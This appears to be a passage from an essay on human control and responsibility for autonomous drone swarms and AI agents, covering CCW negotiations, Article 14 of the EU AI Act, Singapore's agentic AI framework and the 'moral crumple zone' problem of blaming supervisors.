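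The situation can also change after launch, as it did when the families arrived. The standard answer is to keep durations short and areas small, which makes such a change less likely. Suppose civilian vehicles enter each square kilometre independently, about once every ten hours. The chance that at least one arrives is about 81 per cent in 25 square kilometres over 40 minutes (1 − e^−1.67), but less than 2 per cent in one square kilometre over ten minutes. However, armies want swarms partly to search large areas for moving targets, and a swarm confined to one square kilometre for ten minutes would often find nothing.

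Crews who control ordinary drones or aircraft check, before the final decision to attack, whether the situation has changed. Slow connections and simple sensors make this difficult for the operator of a swarm. Verbruggen nevertheless concludes that some control after launch is necessary, because a swarm has far more possible actions than a munition.

Finally, an armed swarm may be unable to keep to its limits. The "radars only" limit depends on the drones recognising radars. If they mistake one truck in a hundred for a radar and examine 200 trucks, they will wrongly select two on average. The limit of five attacks requires a shared count, which jamming would interrupt. Giving five particular drones one attack each would avoid this, but the swarm would lose an attack for each of those drones that the enemy shot down.

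The argument therefore works for short missions against objects in places without civilians, such as open sea or desert, if recognition is reliable. It fails in a town, where a person must still be able to call off an attack. The same distinction applies to software. A stock agent's daily budget and list of approved products limit its worst possible purchase to one the shop's owner can afford, so the owner has real control over purchases without seeing them. The owner has no such control over a customer-service agent that is allowed to promise anything.

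### What governments had agreed by late 2026

US policy already relies on limits. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, revised in 2023, requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person need not approve every strike, but the weapon must complete its attacks within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions, or else break off or get further instructions. Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

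Governments discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the convention's group of experts, the GGE on LAWS, recommended restricting the types of targets, duration, area and number of attacks that a weapon can carry out autonomously. The weapon was not to change its mission significantly without a human, and either people had to be able to deactivate it in time or it had to disable itself. A weapon would count as autonomous even if a person had set the parameters of its targets, so a commander could not escape the rules simply by citing those limits.

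The draft dropped an earlier clause that would have required states to ensure that a weapon's effects were predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked for the clause to be restored. Its loss matters for the tracing condition because people can hardly answer for effects that nobody can explain to them. Human Rights Watch also wanted an explicit ban on weapons that inherently lack human control, since the draft required control without saying that weapons without it were illegal.

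The experts finished a final version on 4 September 2026. The Permanent Representation of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reported that all 128 member states had agreed on these basic elements. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a meeting held the following week, shows that they still disagreed about a lot. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Russia accepted that human control was important but wanted each state to decide what form it should take. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey said that "control and human judgment" should not be read as requiring constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

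Turkey's reading allows a swarm to receive its limits before launch and no orders afterwards. This is reasonable, since hardly anyone proposes constant direct control. But states can accept the same wording and still disagree on the harder question of whether a person must be able to step in at all.

The convention's review conference in November did not settle this. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from countries including the United States and Russia prevented a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The US preferred voluntary norms. The conference gave the experts until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument and put off deciding whether it will be binding. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate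 mandate to negotiate one.

### Article 14 and groups of agents

The European Union's AI Act does not cover military systems, but for some civilian uses it spells out what a human overseer must be able to do. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" AI systems. Whoever supplies such a system must design it so that, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it can:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
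- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely

Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. With some exceptions, Article 14 requires two people to separately confirm any remote identification that a system makes from biometric data. Otherwise it does not require anyone to approve individual outputs, so it leaves room for indirect control.

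These duties were due to start in August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

Most of the shop's agents would not be high-risk. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, customer service mainly brings duties on transparency and personal data, unless the agents help make decisions about credit or insurance. Recruitment, however, is high-risk. Suppose the owner needs extra staff for Christmas and buys four agents from four suppliers. One reads applications, one ranks applicants, one arranges interviews and one sends rejections.

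Each supplier can provide instructions and a stop button for its own agent, but no one has supplied the four agents as a group. The Act regulates AI systems and does not define an agent, so it is unclear whether the owner has bought four systems or built one. If the group counts as one system, the owner may have taken on a supplier's duties without realising it.

The overseer's powers are also much less useful in a chain of agents. Stopping the ranking agent does not stop the rejecting agent, which could keep sending emails based on the old ranking. The overseer can reverse the ranking, but an applicant who has received a rejection may already have accepted another job. An overseer could also understand each agent well and still miss that the first agent shortens long applications, which causes the second to rank experienced people too low.

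Treating the four agents as one system would help. The combined system would need one log that follows each applicant through every step, and one stop button that halts the agents in the right order. *AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends starting with a complete list of an agent's external actions, its data, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. The owner could draw up this list for the group. The paper concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently comply if their behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had not published guidance specifically on agents.

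### Singapore's checkpoints

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, advises organisations to choose suitable tasks and limit each agent's tools, data and autonomy before it starts. It then advises them to define checkpoints where a person must approve the next step, particularly before high-stakes or irreversible actions.

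| | Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding, from December 2027 at the earliest | Voluntary |
| Which systems | High-risk AI systems | AI agents in general |
| Before the work starts | The supplier makes oversight possible | The organisation limits what the agents can do and reach |
| During the work | People can monitor, override and stop the system | People approve actions at chosen checkpoints |
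| Groups of agents | No separate rules | Testing of agents together as well as individually |

The framework suits a swarm better because it starts with what the agents can do and access. It also helps the owner find the weak point in the recruitment example, the moment before the rejections go out. But approving rejections one at a time could soon become a reflex, as it did with Claude Code's permission requests. The owner would do better to approve the criteria first, then check the borderline cases before releasing the emails as a batch. The framework warns of automation bias and recommends regular checks on whether human oversight is working.

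The framework is voluntary, so it gives a rejected applicant no new rights. The organisation remains legally responsible for what its agents do, but the applicant has to rely on other laws to enforce that responsibility.

### The moral crumple zone

Naming a human supervisor can also make matters worse, because that person may be blamed for the failure of a complex automated system they had little control over. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares the person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

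One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew lost control of the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand, and it returned control to this crew when they most needed that practice. Accounts that attribute the crash only to pilot error leave out the people who designed this arrangement.

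Verbruggen has the same worry about military swarms, and doubts whether it is just to hold operators accountable for a weapon they struggle to control. In the shop, the person most likely to be blamed unfairly is an arbiter on the night shift. Suppose two agents disagree about whether a kettle is a fire hazard. The arbiter sees a two-line summary that leaves out three reports of sparks, has 20 seconds before the next case, and lets sales continue. A kettle then sets fire to a customer's kitchen. The log shows a human decision, so the company can blame the arbiter.

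The tracing condition gives the arbiter a defence. It requires a person who was in a position to understand what the system could do, and an arbiter who saw only the summary was not in that position. A company therefore doesn't meet the condition just by naming someone as responsible. The search for a responsible person has to continue to whoever wrote the software that produces the summaries, or whoever decided that 20 seconds was enough.

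How far the search has to go depends on the type of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that some duties to compensate require only a fairly simple causal link, while criminal guilt usually depends on knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Responsibility for compensation is therefore easier to establish. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The passenger didn't have to find an employee who had foreseen the mistake. But after an unlawful attack by a swarm, prosecutors may have to prove what a particular commander knew.

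Preventing a moral crumple zone requires giving each person duties that match what they can control.

Designers can control how the system behaves and what its supervisors see. They should test agents in groups, state the conditions in which the limits stop working, and make sure summaries for supervisors include the facts that could change a decision. They often can't yet test for everything that matters. According to an essay from SIPRI, most safety evaluations take place inside individual AI laboratories, and no framework requires or enables laboratories to test how their agents interact with those of other companies. Until one does, designers should at least warn their customers about this gap in testing.

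Deployers, such as the commander or the shop's owner, choose the task, the limits and the number of supervisors. They should answer for those choices, including what happens by default when nobody replies to an escalation. They must also give each supervisor enough time, information and authority to refuse. The UN experts' draft similarly asked states to provide understandable controls, written guidance and training. Making the night shift responsible for 300 agents in an employment contract does not give supervisors any of these things.

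Arbiters control only their own rulings. They should read the information they are given, explain their reasons, and say when they don't know enough to decide or have too many cases. If the three reports of sparks had been on the screen and the arbiter had had ten minutes to read them, the arbiter would deserve much of the blame for the fire. The log therefore needs to record what the arbiter could see, how long they had, and what they decided.

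With responsibility divided this way, the kettle could catch fire even though everybody had done their duty. Nobody would then deserve blame, but somebody would still have to pay for the damage. The shop is the natural choice, because it profits from the agents and can insure itself against what they do.
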